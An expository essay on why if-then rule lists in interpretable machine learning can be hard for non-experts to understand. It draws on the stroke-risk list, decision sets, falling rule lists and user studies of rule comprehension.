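# Why rule-list explanations can be hard for non-experts to interpret

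## What a rule list is and what it means to understand one

A rule list is a predictive model written as a chain of if-then statements. It takes facts about a case, such as a patient's age and diagnoses, and returns a prediction, such as the patient's risk of a stroke. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s also ran on if-then rules, but in machine learning an algorithm finds the rules in data. Researchers often call rule lists interpretable, roughly meaning that a person can understand how the model arrives at its predictions. The usual reason they give is that anyone can read an if-then sentence. That reason is weaker than it looks when the reader is a non-expert, meaning someone who lacks training in logic and machine learning, in the subject the rules are about, or in both.

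The smallest part of a rule list is a condition, a single test on one attribute, such as "age over 60". A rule joins one or more conditions with "and" and attaches a prediction to them. A rule list, often called a "decision list", connects its rules with "else if", and the first rule whose conditions all hold determines the prediction. The rules below it don't affect that case. The final "else" is the default rule, which has no conditions and supplies the prediction when no earlier rule applies.

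### A list for predicting strokes

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, learned a rule list for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that makes strokes more likely. They took the records of 12,586 patients from a database of Medicaid claims, of whom 1,786 (14%) had a stroke within a year of the diagnosis. The algorithm could choose among more than 4,100 attributes, covering every drug and condition on record as well as age and gender. It first collected combinations of at most two conditions that occurred often in the data, then searched for an ordered selection of them that fitted the outcomes, with a built-in preference for short lists. This is one of the lists that came out, in full:

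| Order | Conditions | Stroke risk within a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| If | hemiplegia and age over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| Else if | cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| Else if | transient ischaemic attack | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| Else if | narrowed or blocked carotid artery, no infarction | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
| Else if | altered state of consciousness and age over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
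| Else if | age 70 or under | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| Else | (default rule) | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

Hemiplegia is paralysis of one whole side of the body, often caused by a severe stroke. A cerebrovascular disorder indicates an earlier stroke, and a transient ischaemic attack is a "mini-stroke". The carotid arteries run through the neck. An infarction is the death of tissue that has lost its blood supply.

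An invented patient is a 68-year-old man whose record contains only one of these diagnoses, an altered state of consciousness. The first rule fails because "and" requires both conditions to hold, and he is over 60 but has no hemiplegia. The next three rules fail because he has no cerebrovascular disorder, transient ischaemic attack or carotid disease. Both conditions of the fifth rule hold, so his predicted risk is 16.0% and the reader stops there. He also meets the condition of the sixth rule, since he is under 70, but the 4.6% beside it is not his risk. A 75-year-old woman with none of the diagnoses would match none of the six rules, so she would get the default risk of 8.7%.

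The percentages come from counting. For each rule, the algorithm looks at the patients who satisfy that rule and none of the rules above it, and calculates

risk = (strokes + 1) / (patients + 2).

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate away from 0% and 100% when there are few patients. If 100 patients reached a rule and 15 had strokes, the estimate would be 16/102, or 15.7%. The interval beside each risk contains the true figure with 95% probability, given the model's assumptions.

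Decision sets and decision trees are built from the same parts as rule lists. A decision set (or rule set) is an unordered collection of rules, each of which can be read on its own, but a case may satisfy two rules that predict different things. In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) use a rule's prediction if it is the only rule the case satisfies, a default label if the case satisfies none, and a tie-breaking procedure if it satisfies several. The default or the tie-break decided between 14% and 22% of cases in their experiments, so the rules alone do not fully explain a decision set's predictions either. A decision tree arranges its conditions as forks, and each case follows one path from the top to a prediction. As Letham and colleagues point out, any tree can be rewritten as a list, and any list is a tree that branches on one side only. The three forms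 can express the same predictions, but they require different work from the reader.

### Lists that are the model and lists that describe one

The stroke list is itself the model. Its predictions come only from the seven lines in the table, so a reader who follows those lines correctly knows exactly how a prediction was made. Many other rule lists describe a separate model that is too complicated to read, such as a neural network. The complicated model is called a black box, and turning it into rules is called rule extraction.

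Some extraction methods work through the arithmetic of the network. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, illustrate theirs with a toy network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). After simplification the network computes two numbers, in which each word stands for 1 if it is true of the tomato and 0 if it is not:

n₁ = max(0, 3 × red + medium + big − 3)

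n₂ = max(0, red + medium + big − 1)

The network predicts "ripe" when n₁ + n₂ is at least 1. For a big red tomato, both numbers are 1, so it predicts "ripe". For a small red tomato or any yellow one, both are 0, so it predicts "not ripe". The network is therefore equivalent to the rule list "if red and big, ripe; else if red and medium, ripe; else not ripe". Other methods don't use the black box's inner workings. They run it on many cases and train a readable model on its predictions. As *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) explains, the readable model learns from the predicted labels rather than the true ones because it is meant to imitate the black box.

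Fidelity measures how closely the extracted rules imitate the original model, most commonly as the share of cases in which the two make the same prediction. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) calculates it with the ordinary formulas for predictive performance, but compares the rules' predictions with the original model's instead of with the true outcomes. Fidelity can differ from accuracy, the share of predictions that match the true outcomes. Suppose a network correctly predicts whether 800 of 1,000 loan applicants will repay, and an extracted list agrees with it on 900. If the list is right about 60 of the 100 applicants on whom they disagree, its accuracy is 82%, compared with the network's 80%, but its fidelity is only 90% because it misdescribes the network's predictions for all 100.

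Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that if a reader cannot know which explanations fall in that tenth, none of them can support trust in the black box. For a single case this seems a little too strong, since anyone with access to both models can check whether their predictions agree. Her second objection, that two models can agree on nearly every case and still rely on different attributes, is harder to answer. In her example, a black box predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data she has worked with, and an explanation model reproduces its predictions with a rule about race. The explanation gives a false account of how the black box works even though the predictions match. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls matching predictions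 external fidelity and matching reasoning internal fidelity. It reports that rule extraction from tree ensembles, which are models that combine many decision trees, still lacks its own methods for measuring internal fidelity.

Rules that match a network more closely also tend to be harder to read. Lal and Mithal promise rules that match the network on any input, but they acknowledge that methods which examine the network's internals generally give less comprehensible results than methods which only imitate it. *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints* (2021), which extracts rules from models that predict personality from spending, warns that data with very many attributes may need so many rules that the user is again left with an incomprehensible explanation. So a reader may follow every line of an extracted list and still come away with a wrong idea of the model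 that made the decision, which cannot happen with the stroke list.

### Why rules have a good name, and Lipton's doubt

Rules are considered easy to interpret partly because they resemble ordinary speech. In the textbook chapter *Decision Rules*, Molnar considers them probably the most interpretable of all prediction models, provided that the attributes are intelligible, the rules are few, each rule has at most about three conditions, and the rules form an ordered list or a set without overlaps. People tend to omit these qualifications when they repeat the claim. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* traces the label "intrinsically interpretable" to psychological studies in which people quickly grasped such structures, at least when there were relatively few conditions. Rudin argues that a model people can read provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.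 She also argues that readability does not necessarily reduce accuracy when the data consist of meaningful attributes, and cites a three-rule list that predicts re-arrest about as well as a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs.

The stroke data give her some support. Letham and colleagues measured how often each model would assign a higher risk to a patient who had a stroke than to one who did not. Their lists scored 0.756 on average, compared with 0.721 for CHADS₂, a points score that doctors already used. Random forests, which combine too many decision trees for anyone to read as a whole, scored 0.774, so the readable lists did only slightly worse in this case.

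Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, suggests that, strictly, a model is transparent if a person can take it in as a whole and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. He calls this simulatability. By that standard, no type of model is inherently interpretable, and an "unwieldy" rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) likewise counts a single-neuron network as simulatable, but not a rule system with too many rules. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined and sorts models by Lipton's categories.

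Molnar and Lipton disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests, because Molnar's provisos already exclude the lists that Lipton has in mind. Lipton rejects the inference that people can understand a model because it consists of rules. He also notes that size can mean either how big the whole model is or how much work one prediction takes. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten tests for any one case. Rudin makes a similar point in defence of large decision sets. A bank's model might contain hundreds of rules for refusing a loan, but a refused applicant would need to see only one that she met. Rule lists benefit less from this, because a case reaches the 200th rule only after failing to match the first 199.

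### Three ways to understand a rule

So far "understand" has mostly meant "follow", but being able to follow a model is only one part of interpretability. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) divides interpretability into three aspects and illustrates them with weather examples. Syntactic interpretability is the ability to grasp what the model states. A model on which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days does very well on this aspect, because a child could apply it. It does badly on epistemic interpretability, which is agreement with what people already know about the subject. Pragmatic interpretability is whether the model serves its purpose. "Tomorrow will be roughly as warm as today" is easy to follow and fits experience, but it gives someone who wants a weather forecast almost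 no new information.

For each aspect, they define a property for comparing two models. One model is more comprehensible than another if a user makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. It is more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge, for instance that a past stroke should not lower the risk of another. It is more plausible if a user is more likely to accept it. An experimenter can measure comprehensibility by counting errors, but has to ask people what they think to measure plausibility. A model can be easy to comprehend and still be implausible. For example, a model with only a default rule, such as "Every patient has a 14% risk", is impossible to misapply, but any cardiologist would reject it.

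Fürnkranz and colleagues introduce plausibility as a pragmatic matter but also list it under the epistemic aspect of their scheme. Their hesitation is understandable, since people accept rules for many reasons besides usefulness. A reader can find a rule convincing and still be no better equipped for the task. They also hold that a model must fit the user's prior knowledge before it can have pragmatic value. This is doubtful as a general law, because a rule that contradicts a reader's beliefs is sometimes useful.

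### Which non-expert?

A cardiologist who reads the stroke list knows every term in it and can tell whether the risks look sensible, but she may never have had to reason formally about a chain of "else if". A programmer understands the chain but does not know whether carotid disease should matter more than a mini-stroke. Both are non-experts, but the cardiologist goes wrong when she applies the list and the programmer when he judges it, though he may also have trouble applying it if he does not know what hemiplegia is. The patient may well lack both kinds of training. Letham and colleagues aimed to build models interpretable to "human experts", a more modest aim than people often attribute to rule lists.

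The same distinction affects how far an experiment's results generalize. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their medical rules on 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford, all familiar with "and", "or" and if-then-else structures but presumably not trained in medicine. Their results probably understate the difficulty a lay reader would have. If these students struggle with a rule list, people without their training are unlikely to do better, but the students' success would not show that a patient or loan applicant could understand it. Fürnkranz and colleagues instead asked crowdworkers, whom they did not expect to have expert knowledge, to compare pairs of rules on everyday subjects. The kind of reasoning a list requires also matters. *No silver bullet* observes that finding the shortest logically correct reason for a list's prediction takes a degree of logical reasoning that may not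 come immediately to the average decision-maker.

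## Why each rule depends on the rules above it

In the stroke example, the 4.6% risk for "age 70 or under" did not apply to the 68-year-old patient, because an earlier rule had already decided his case. To know which patients a rule decides, a reader has to combine the rule's own conditions with the failure of every rule above it. This combination is the rule's effective condition. If C₁ stands for the conditions of the first rule, C₂ for those of the second and so on, rule k makes the prediction when

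Cₖ and not C₁ and not C₂ … and not Cₖ₋₁.

Only the top rule of a list applies to everyone who meets its printed conditions. The default rule has no conditions of its own, so it applies to everyone who doesn't match any of the rules above it.

### Two conditions that turn out to be six

Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rule list for diagnosing patients, which an algorithm learned from about 150,000 medical records. The last column below gives the number of conditions in each rule plus those in all the rules above it. The scales for body-mass index (BMI) and doctor visits are evidently not the usual ones, since very few adults have a BMI below 15 on the usual scale.

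| Order | Conditions | Prediction | Own conditions | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If | respiratory illness and smoker and age 50 or over | lung cancer | 3 | 3 |
| Else if | risk of depression | depression | 1 | 4 |
| Else if | BMI at least 0.2 and age 60 or over | diabetes | 2 | 6 |
| Else if | headaches and dizziness | depression | 2 | 8 |
| Else if | doctor visits at least 0.3 | diabetes | 1 | 9 |
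| Else if | tired disposition | depression | 1 | 10 |
| Else | (default rule) | diabetes | 0 | 10 |

The third rule looks as if it covers anyone aged 60 or over with a BMI of at least 0.2. Its effective condition is

The rule applies to people who have a BMI of at least 0.2 and are 60 or over, unless they are smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, or are at risk of depression.

A careful reader can shorten this a little. Everyone aged 60 or over is over 50, so the lung cancer rule fails for these patients only if they have no respiratory illness or do not smoke. The diabetes rule therefore decides the prediction for patients aged 60 or over who have a BMI of at least 0.2, have no risk of depression, and either have no respiratory illness or do not smoke. Someone who reads the diabetes rule alone will predict diabetes for a 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a BMI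 of 0.3, but the list predicts lung cancer.

The rule "age 70 or under" in the stroke list also depends on the rules above it. Its 4.6% risk applies only to people in that age range with no cerebrovascular disorder, mini-stroke or carotid disease and, if they are over 60, neither hemiplegia nor an altered state of consciousness. A 65-year-old woman whose only diagnosis is a mini-stroke would be misled if she took 4.6% as the risk for her age group, because her risk under the list is 23.8%, about five times as high.

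### How fast the conditions accumulate

The number of checks grows steadily down a list, but the number of ways to satisfy an effective condition can grow exponentially. Suppose a list has five rules with three conditions each. To confirm that the fifth rule decides a case, a reader may have to check all 15 conditions. Writing out the negations takes even more work, because a rule with conditions A, B and C fails if any one of them is false. A case reaches the fifth rule only if the first four all fail, which can happen in 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, and the fifth rule's own three conditions must also hold. In general, if every rule has m conditions, the rule in position k involves up to m × k checks and up to mᵏ⁻¹ combinations. With three conditions per rule, the tenth rule involves up to 30 checks and 19,683 combinations.

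Both figures are upper limits. A reader following a single case can stop checking a rule once one condition fails, so she may need as few as seven checks to confirm that the fifth rule applies, one for each of the four rules that fail and three for the fifth. Conditions on the same attribute reduce the number of combinations, as age did in the disease list. Rules with one condition don't increase it, because a condition such as "transient ischaemic attack" can fail in only one way. A list of ten one-condition rules therefore takes at most ten checks to reach the bottom and leaves only one combination to write out. This is a good defence of lists like the one for strokes, whose algorithm allowed at most two conditions per rule.

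The problem also disappears if no case can satisfy two rules. *How should involved if-statement conditionals be structured* (2020), a post on the programming blog The Shape of Code, gives an example that tests whether a number is between 0 and 10, "else if" it is between 20 and 30. No number passes both tests, so the "else" adds no condition and a reader can interpret each test by itself. Rules about patients are rarely mutually exclusive, since one person can have several diagnoses.

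### Reading forwards and reading backwards

The 81 combinations matter when a reader wants to know which patients receive a particular prediction, for example because she has to describe the patients whom the disease list labels as depressed. That label appears in three places, each with different rules above it. A reader who only wants the prediction for one patient can ignore the combinations.

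Psychologists who studied programming separated these two tasks in the 1970s. Sime, Green and Guest called the forward task tracing, or following the order in which a program runs its instructions. They called the backward task taxonomizing, or finding the conditions under which an action occurs. The distinction grew out of experiments on how people write conditional statements. *Psychological evaluation of two conditional constructions used in computer languages* (Sime, Green and Guest, 1999, originally published in 1973) reported the first of these experiments. It compared a nested form, in which one if-then-else can sit inside another, with a jump form, in which a condition sends the computer to a labelled line elsewhere in the program. The nested form was easier for unskilled users.

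*Conditional Statements and Program Coding* (Vessey and Weber, 1982) describes the experiments in more detail. Inexperienced programmers wrote five small programs to cook food for a "mechanical hare", which made a noise if its meal came out wrong. When they used jumps, more of them ran out of time and they made more logic errors. A second experiment, with complete beginners, added a form of nesting that replaces "else" with the negated condition, as in "if juicy, fry; not juicy, boil; end juicy". The beginners made fewer logic errors with this form than with ordinary nesting, and they corrected their programs faster.

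Green (1977) tested reading separately from writing in *Conditional program statements and their comprehensibility to professional programmers* by giving professionals short finished programs. In the forward task, he told them which conditions were true and asked what the program would do, and the program's form made very little difference. In the backward task, he named an action and asked which conditions would lead to it. On this task, the programmers were 15% faster with the repeated negations than with jumps, and 7% faster than with ordinary nesting.

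Vessey and Weber doubt that these experiments show much about jumps, because the experimenters indented the nested programs but not the ones with jumps. They add that the beginners had no training in program design. Neither objection affects the 7% difference, since both nested forms were indented and Green's readers were professionals. That difference is the most relevant one for rule lists, in which "else" stands for negated conditions that the reader has to look up. The advantage is small, though it might be larger in longer programs, and writing out the negations soon becomes impractical. In the invented five-rule list, the last rule would have to repeat twelve conditions from the rules above it.

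Chattratichart and Kuljis (2001) trace the "match-mismatch hypothesis" to this research. It holds, roughly, that people perform best when a notation displays the kind of information their task requires. On that view, a rule list suits a doctor assessing one patient better than a regulator who wants to know which patients the model considers high-risk.

A flat chain is not necessarily easier to read than a nested structure. *Ifs and thens* reports an experiment on turning nested conditionals into "else if" chains, which have the shape of a rule list. The chains were only slightly better under the best conditions and much worse under unsuitable ones. The paper concludes that perceptual cues to a program's structure matter more than theories about how programmers think. At least for programs, the experiment gives little support to the common belief, mentioned by Lakkaraju and colleagues, that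 a decision list is easier to interpret than a general decision tree because its structure is simpler. A rule list printed in the usual way also offers few cues, since the second rule and the twentieth look alike even though the twentieth depends on many more rules.

### Students describe a list and a set

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the backward task on rule models. Each of their 47 data mining students saw either a decision set or a decision list, both learned from the medical records. The decision set was learned by the researchers' own method, and the decision list by the method that Letham and colleagues had used for strokes. Ten true-or-false questions gave a few facts about a hypothetical patient and asked whether they were enough to be "absolutely sure" of a diagnosis. For example, smoking and a respiratory illness are not enough for the lung cancer rule, which also requires an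 age of 50 or over. Two further questions asked for a written description of the patients with a particular disease. Two evaluators marked these descriptions independently, and the researchers kept only the 89% on which the evaluators agreed.

| Task | Measure | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions | correct answers | 97% | 82% |
| | average time | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
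| Written descriptions | correct answers | 81% | 17% |
| | average time, correct answers only | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| | average length, correct answers only | 31 words | 121 words |

Guessing would get 50% of the true-or-false questions right, so the students understood a good deal of the list. They still got 18% of the answers wrong, compared with 3% for the set. The gap is much wider for the descriptions, but the times and word counts for the list come from very few answers. If half the students saw the list, they wrote about 47 descriptions, and only about eight were correct.

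The mistakes fit the explanation in terms of effective conditions. With the list, one of the most common was to leave out the condition that earlier rules must not apply. Some students mentioned other diseases, writing for instance that a patient without a diagnosis of lung cancer was likely to have depression. Others explained only one of several rules for a disease. Students who read the set also made this last mistake, and sometimes left a condition out of a rule. Students in both groups usually described a disease as a collection of unconnected alternative conditions. This is how a decision set works, but it gives the wrong answer for a list, so many students were in effect reading the list as a set.

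However, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of "else". Different algorithms selected the rules, and one may have found rules that are easier to describe. The list also left out two rare blood cancers that the set covered. Rule length differed too. Lakkaraju and colleagues report an average of 3.2 conditions per rule for the set and 8.5 for the list, but the list's figure also counts the conditions of all the rules above each rule. If the list's 11 rules were of similar length, each had only about 1.4 conditions of its own. The list would then probably have been much shorter than the set, which had 12 rules, so the amount of text is unlikely to explain the list's poor results.

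The researchers had also designed the winning format and chose tasks that suit it. To describe a disease correctly from a list, a student had to include the negations, but could have ignored most of them when diagnosing a single patient. A better test would express identical predictions in both formats and ask participants to diagnose patients and describe diseases using each. Even that would not show how lay readers would do unless some of them took part.

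*Multi-value Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification with Feature-Efficient Representations* (Wang, 2018) gives some evidence on the forward task. Wang asked 66 students on a machine learning course, who had passed a screening question about rules, to apply models that predict whether credit card customers will default. Each student used one model from each of five methods to classify two customers, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the model's prediction. The students did worst with the ordered rule list, although it averaged 15 conditions and three of the other four models had more.

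Wang hypothesizes that "else if" made the list harder. One reason for caution is that Wang treats the other four models as unordered, but Lakkaraju and colleagues class one of them, CBA, as a decision list too. Students did better with CBA than with the list that came last, even though CBA averaged 35 conditions. Wang had also helped to develop the two methods that scored highest. In both studies, students did worse with at least some ordered lists, but neither study establishes how much of the difficulty comes from the order itself.

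### What happens when the order goes

If the unprinted failures cause the trouble, an obvious remedy is to remove the order and use a decision set, but then the rules can conflict. The decision set that Lakkaraju and colleagues print beside their disease list contains these two rules:

- If respiratory illness and smoker and age 50 or over, then lung cancer.
- If smoker and BMI at least 0.2 and age 60 or over, then diabetes.

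The 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a BMI of 0.3 satisfies both rules, and this overlap is harmful because their predictions differ. The tie-breaking procedure picks the rule with the higher F1 score on the training data, a measure that combines how often the rule is right with how many patients with the disease it finds. The scores do not appear beside the rules, so a reader cannot work out the prediction from the rules alone. The rule list clearly predicts lung cancer for the same patient because its lung cancer rule comes first.

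Decision sets can also fail to cover some patients. A patient who satisfies none of the rules is assigned the most common disease in the training data, which gives the reader no information specific to that patient. In the medical records, 13% of patients satisfied none of the rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues say that the default and the tie-break apply "infrequently", but 14% to 22% of cases is too many to treat as a minor exception. Rules in a set can also conflict, so "patients who meet these conditions get this diagnosis" is strictly true only when no competing rule applies. Rules in a list have the same kind of unprinted condition.

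A learning algorithm can limit the overlap. Lakkaraju and colleagues include a penalty for it, and when they removed the penalty, their measure of overlap on the medical records rose from 0.09 to 0.16. Predictive performance on these records hardly changed, at 61.0 instead of 61.2 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

Getting rid of harmful overlap altogether can be expensive, because the set has to spell out the exclusions that a list leaves to "else". In the disease list, "risk of depression" comes after the lung cancer rule. To express the same thing without an order, a set needs three rules for depression:

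- risk of depression and no respiratory illness;
- risk of depression and not a smoker;
- risk of depression and under 50.

These three rules overlap, but this is harmless because they all predict depression. Converting the invented list of five three-condition rules in the same way could produce as many as 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 rules, and long rule sets have their own difficulties. The word "else" keeps lists compact but also makes them hard to describe.

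### Putting the highest risk first

Another remedy keeps the order but gives it a meaning. In a falling rule list, which Wang and Rudin (2014), in *Falling Rule Lists*, introduced with medicine in mind, the predicted risk decreases with every step down the list. Doctors often look for the most serious possibilities first, and a falling list follows that routine. This example predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant:

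| Order | Conditions | Risk of malignancy | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| If | irregular shape and age 60 or over | 85.2% | 230 |
| Else if | spiculated (spiky) margin and age 45 or over | 78.1% | 64 |
| Else if | ill-defined margin and age 60 or over | 69.2% | 39 |
| Else if | irregular shape | 63.4% | 153 |
| Else if | lobular shape and density at least 2 | 39.7% | 63 |
| Else if | round shape and age 60 or over | 26.1% | 46 |
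| Else | (default rule) | 10.4% | 366 |

A doctor who wants to find every patient with a predicted risk above 60% can stop after the fourth rule. The first four rules cover 486 of the 961 patients, and nobody further down can have a higher predicted risk. The order also makes mistakes about the effective condition less dangerous. A reader who sees only the line "irregular shape: 63.4%" can still conclude that the predicted risk for an irregular tumour is at least 63.4%, because it is exactly 63.4% if no earlier rule applies and higher if one does. In the disease list, ignoring the earlier rules can produce a different diagnosis.

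The stroke list almost has this form. Its risks fall except in two places, where they rise from 15.8% to 16.0% and from 4.6% for people aged 70 or under to 8.7% for the default. The second exception is easy to remove. If the list ended with "else if age over 70, 8.7%; else 4.6%", the older, higher-risk group would come first and every patient would still receive the same prediction.

Even in falling order, each rule applies only to patients not covered by the rules above it, so its percentage can still mislead someone who wants an exact figure. The 63.4% describes mainly younger patients, although its rule does not mention age, because the top rule has already removed everyone aged 60 or over with an irregular tumour. The two rules that mention an irregular shape cover 383 patients in total, and the percentages imply that 293 of them, or 76.5%, had malignant tumours, so 63.4% is not the risk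 for irregular tumours in general.

The requirement can also reduce accuracy, though Wang and Rudin report that this happens only sometimes and that the loss is generally small. *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists* (Chen, 2017) also offers "softly" falling lists, which relax the strict order. There is less evidence about how falling lists affect readers. Wang and Rudin cite research in which medical experts were more willing to use models that followed a known direction of effect, such as a risk that never falls as a symptom gets worse. Those constraints applied to single attributes instead of a whole list, and willingness to use a model does not show that someone understands it. Falling lists also sort their rules by the risk of a single outcome, so they cannot be used for the disease list, which has six possible diseases.

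## How the number and length of rules affect readers

A rule list can be too big to follow even if it avoids confusing exclusions. Many learning algorithms therefore penalize size, but size can mean several things, and some kinds make a list much harder to follow than others.

### What counts as size

The disease list that Lakkaraju and colleagues printed has six rules and a default. It contains ten conditions, an average of 1.7 per rule, and nine distinct attributes, because age appears twice. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) collects the technical names for such measures. Cardinality is the number of rules, maximum rule length is the number of conditions in the longest rule, and dimensionality is the number of distinct attributes.

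The number of times conditions repeat is another measure of a rule list's size. If age appears in every rule, a reader who knows only the patient's age cannot skip any of them. A list can also define new concepts, such as "older smoker" for "smoker and age 50 or over". These shorten the rules that use them, but the reader has to learn the definitions first.

Reducing the number of rules can make them longer, and shortening them can increase their number. Ten conditions can form ten rules with one condition each or two rules with five each, so an algorithm that penalizes only the number of rules may produce fewer but longer ones. Whoever sets the penalty needs to know whether more rules or longer rules are harder for readers to interpret.

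### What a reader has to keep in mind

Psychologists expect the number and length of rules to matter because working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, has a small capacity. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites Miller's 1956 argument that it holds about seven items. A familiar group of letters or words can count as one item. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who sees only letters, but three to someone who recognizes the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. Similarly, "hemiplegia" is one item to a cardiologist, while a patient may have to remember its definition.

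Readers applying a rule list have to keep track of the facts of the case, the conditions they have already checked and their place in the list. A longer list should mainly slow them down if they can look back at it, but if they are working from memory, forgetting a condition can lead to a wrong answer.

### Recipes and medicines for aliens

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured the effects of different kinds of size separately. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of 452. Participants read decision sets about what an alien likes to eat or which medicines it needs. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and wrote the rules by hand to control the rules' size exactly. Participants had to verify whether a recommended meal or medicine agreed with the rules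 and the facts about the alien.

One experiment varied the number of lines (2, 6 or 10) and the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5). An output with several terms might be "vegetables and candy or spices". Another varied the number of new concepts from one to five, and either named each concept or wrote out its conditions wherever they were needed. A third varied how often the same input conditions appeared.

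Lage and colleagues, a team with most of the same members, ran a similar set of experiments with two more tasks. In the simulation task, participants chose a recommendation themselves. In the counterfactual task, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation suited it. The team recruited 900 people and analysed responses from 367.

The table gives the average time each change added to a correct answer. The ends of each range are the estimates for recipes and medicines, with the smaller first.

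| Change to the decision set | Extra seconds, 2018 | Extra seconds, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3–3.8 | 1.0–1.2 |
| One more term in each output | 1.3–1.7 | 1.6–2.4 |
| One more new concept | 4.6–8.4 | 5.9–6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 11.8–15.3 | 7.9–13.0 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 2.1–2.4 | 0.9–1.9 |

Adding new concepts slowed readers the most. In the 2019 experiments, going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only 8 or 9. In 2018, the same increase in lines had added 26 to 30 seconds. One possible reason for the difference is that every input condition in 2019 appeared three times regardless of the set's length, so participants may have been able to skim the extra lines.

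Only the number of concepts and whether they were named had statistically clear effects for both recipes and medicines in both years. Repetition had no clear effect in 2019. Lage and colleagues write that length had a significant effect only for recipes, but the p-values they report indicate that the effect was for medicines instead.

Extra lines, longer outputs and new concepts all slowed readers down, with little or no loss of accuracy. In the 2019 study, none of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. In the 2018 study, people made slightly more mistakes with longer sets but, if anything, fewer with more new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that difficult material can make readers think more slowly and carefully.

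The design of the experiments partly explains this result. Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed, which encourages people to slow down when a task is hard. They also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. Many of those people were probably rushing to get paid, but the screening would also have removed anyone who tried but could not follow the rules. Only 41% of the 2019 recruits remained, so the results are weak evidence about the readers who struggle most.

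In the 2019 research, people also answered counterfactual questions less accurately than simulation questions, and usually took longer. This matters because someone refused a bank loan, for example, is likely to want to know what would have changed the decision.

Participants' difficulty ratings mostly followed the same pattern as their response times. They rated an explanation as harder to use when it had more lines, longer outputs or more new concepts. However, Lage and colleagues point out that people who finished faster earned more per hour, so the ratings may partly reflect annoyance at the delay.

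### When a named concept helps

Both teams had expected named conditions to save readers time. One decision set in the 2018 experiments defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and then used "windy" in a later rule. Readers had to find the definition, decide whether it applied, and use the result in the later rule. When the rule itself contained "checking the news or coughing", they could check the condition without looking elsewhere.

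In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) give more encouraging evidence about intermediate concepts. They tested how well people understood logic programs, which are also made of rules. Comprehension depended on the program's complexity and on whether its invented concepts were named only with anonymous symbols. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people could sometimes simulate a program faster when they recognized its intermediate concepts.

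These findings are compatible with the alien experiments. "Parent" is a good intermediate concept for explaining "grandparent" because readers already know what it means, and it replaces four separate cases (mother's mother, mother's father, father's mother and father's father) with "a parent of a parent". "Windy" is also a familiar word, but its usual meaning has nothing to do with coughing, so it doesn't help readers and may mislead them.

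A name is also worth learning only if it appears often enough. If a concept stands for c conditions and the rules use it r times, writing it out each time takes c × r conditions. Naming it takes c conditions for the definition and r mentions of the name, or c + r items. Both methods take four items for two conditions used twice, but for three conditions used ten times, the name reduces 30 items to 13. Each named concept in the 2019 experiments appeared only twice after its definition, so naming could do little to shorten the rules. The experiments are good evidence against adding unfamiliar terms to a short rule set, but they do not show that doctors would do better without a familiar term such as "hypertension".

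### When extra steps cause mistakes

A model's size can affect how accurately people work out its predictions, even when they can see the whole model. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. A logistic regression multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. Participants first calculated the model's prediction for one input, then its prediction after a small change to that input. Every answer was yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers analysed responses from the 930 people who passed a simple attention check and said they had tried their best.

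| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The trees did best, but 77% is not very high. If everyone who could not follow the tree guessed, only about 54% worked out the first answer. All the participants had at least a high school education.

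Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that a computer performs to reach each prediction. In a decision tree, each fork takes three operations: one to fetch a value, one to check whether the path has ended and one to compare the value with a threshold. A path with five forks takes 17 operations, and one with ten takes 32. Participants took longer with all the models as the number of operations rose. Their accuracy also fell for trees but showed no clear trend for the other two models, perhaps because those models' operation counts varied less.

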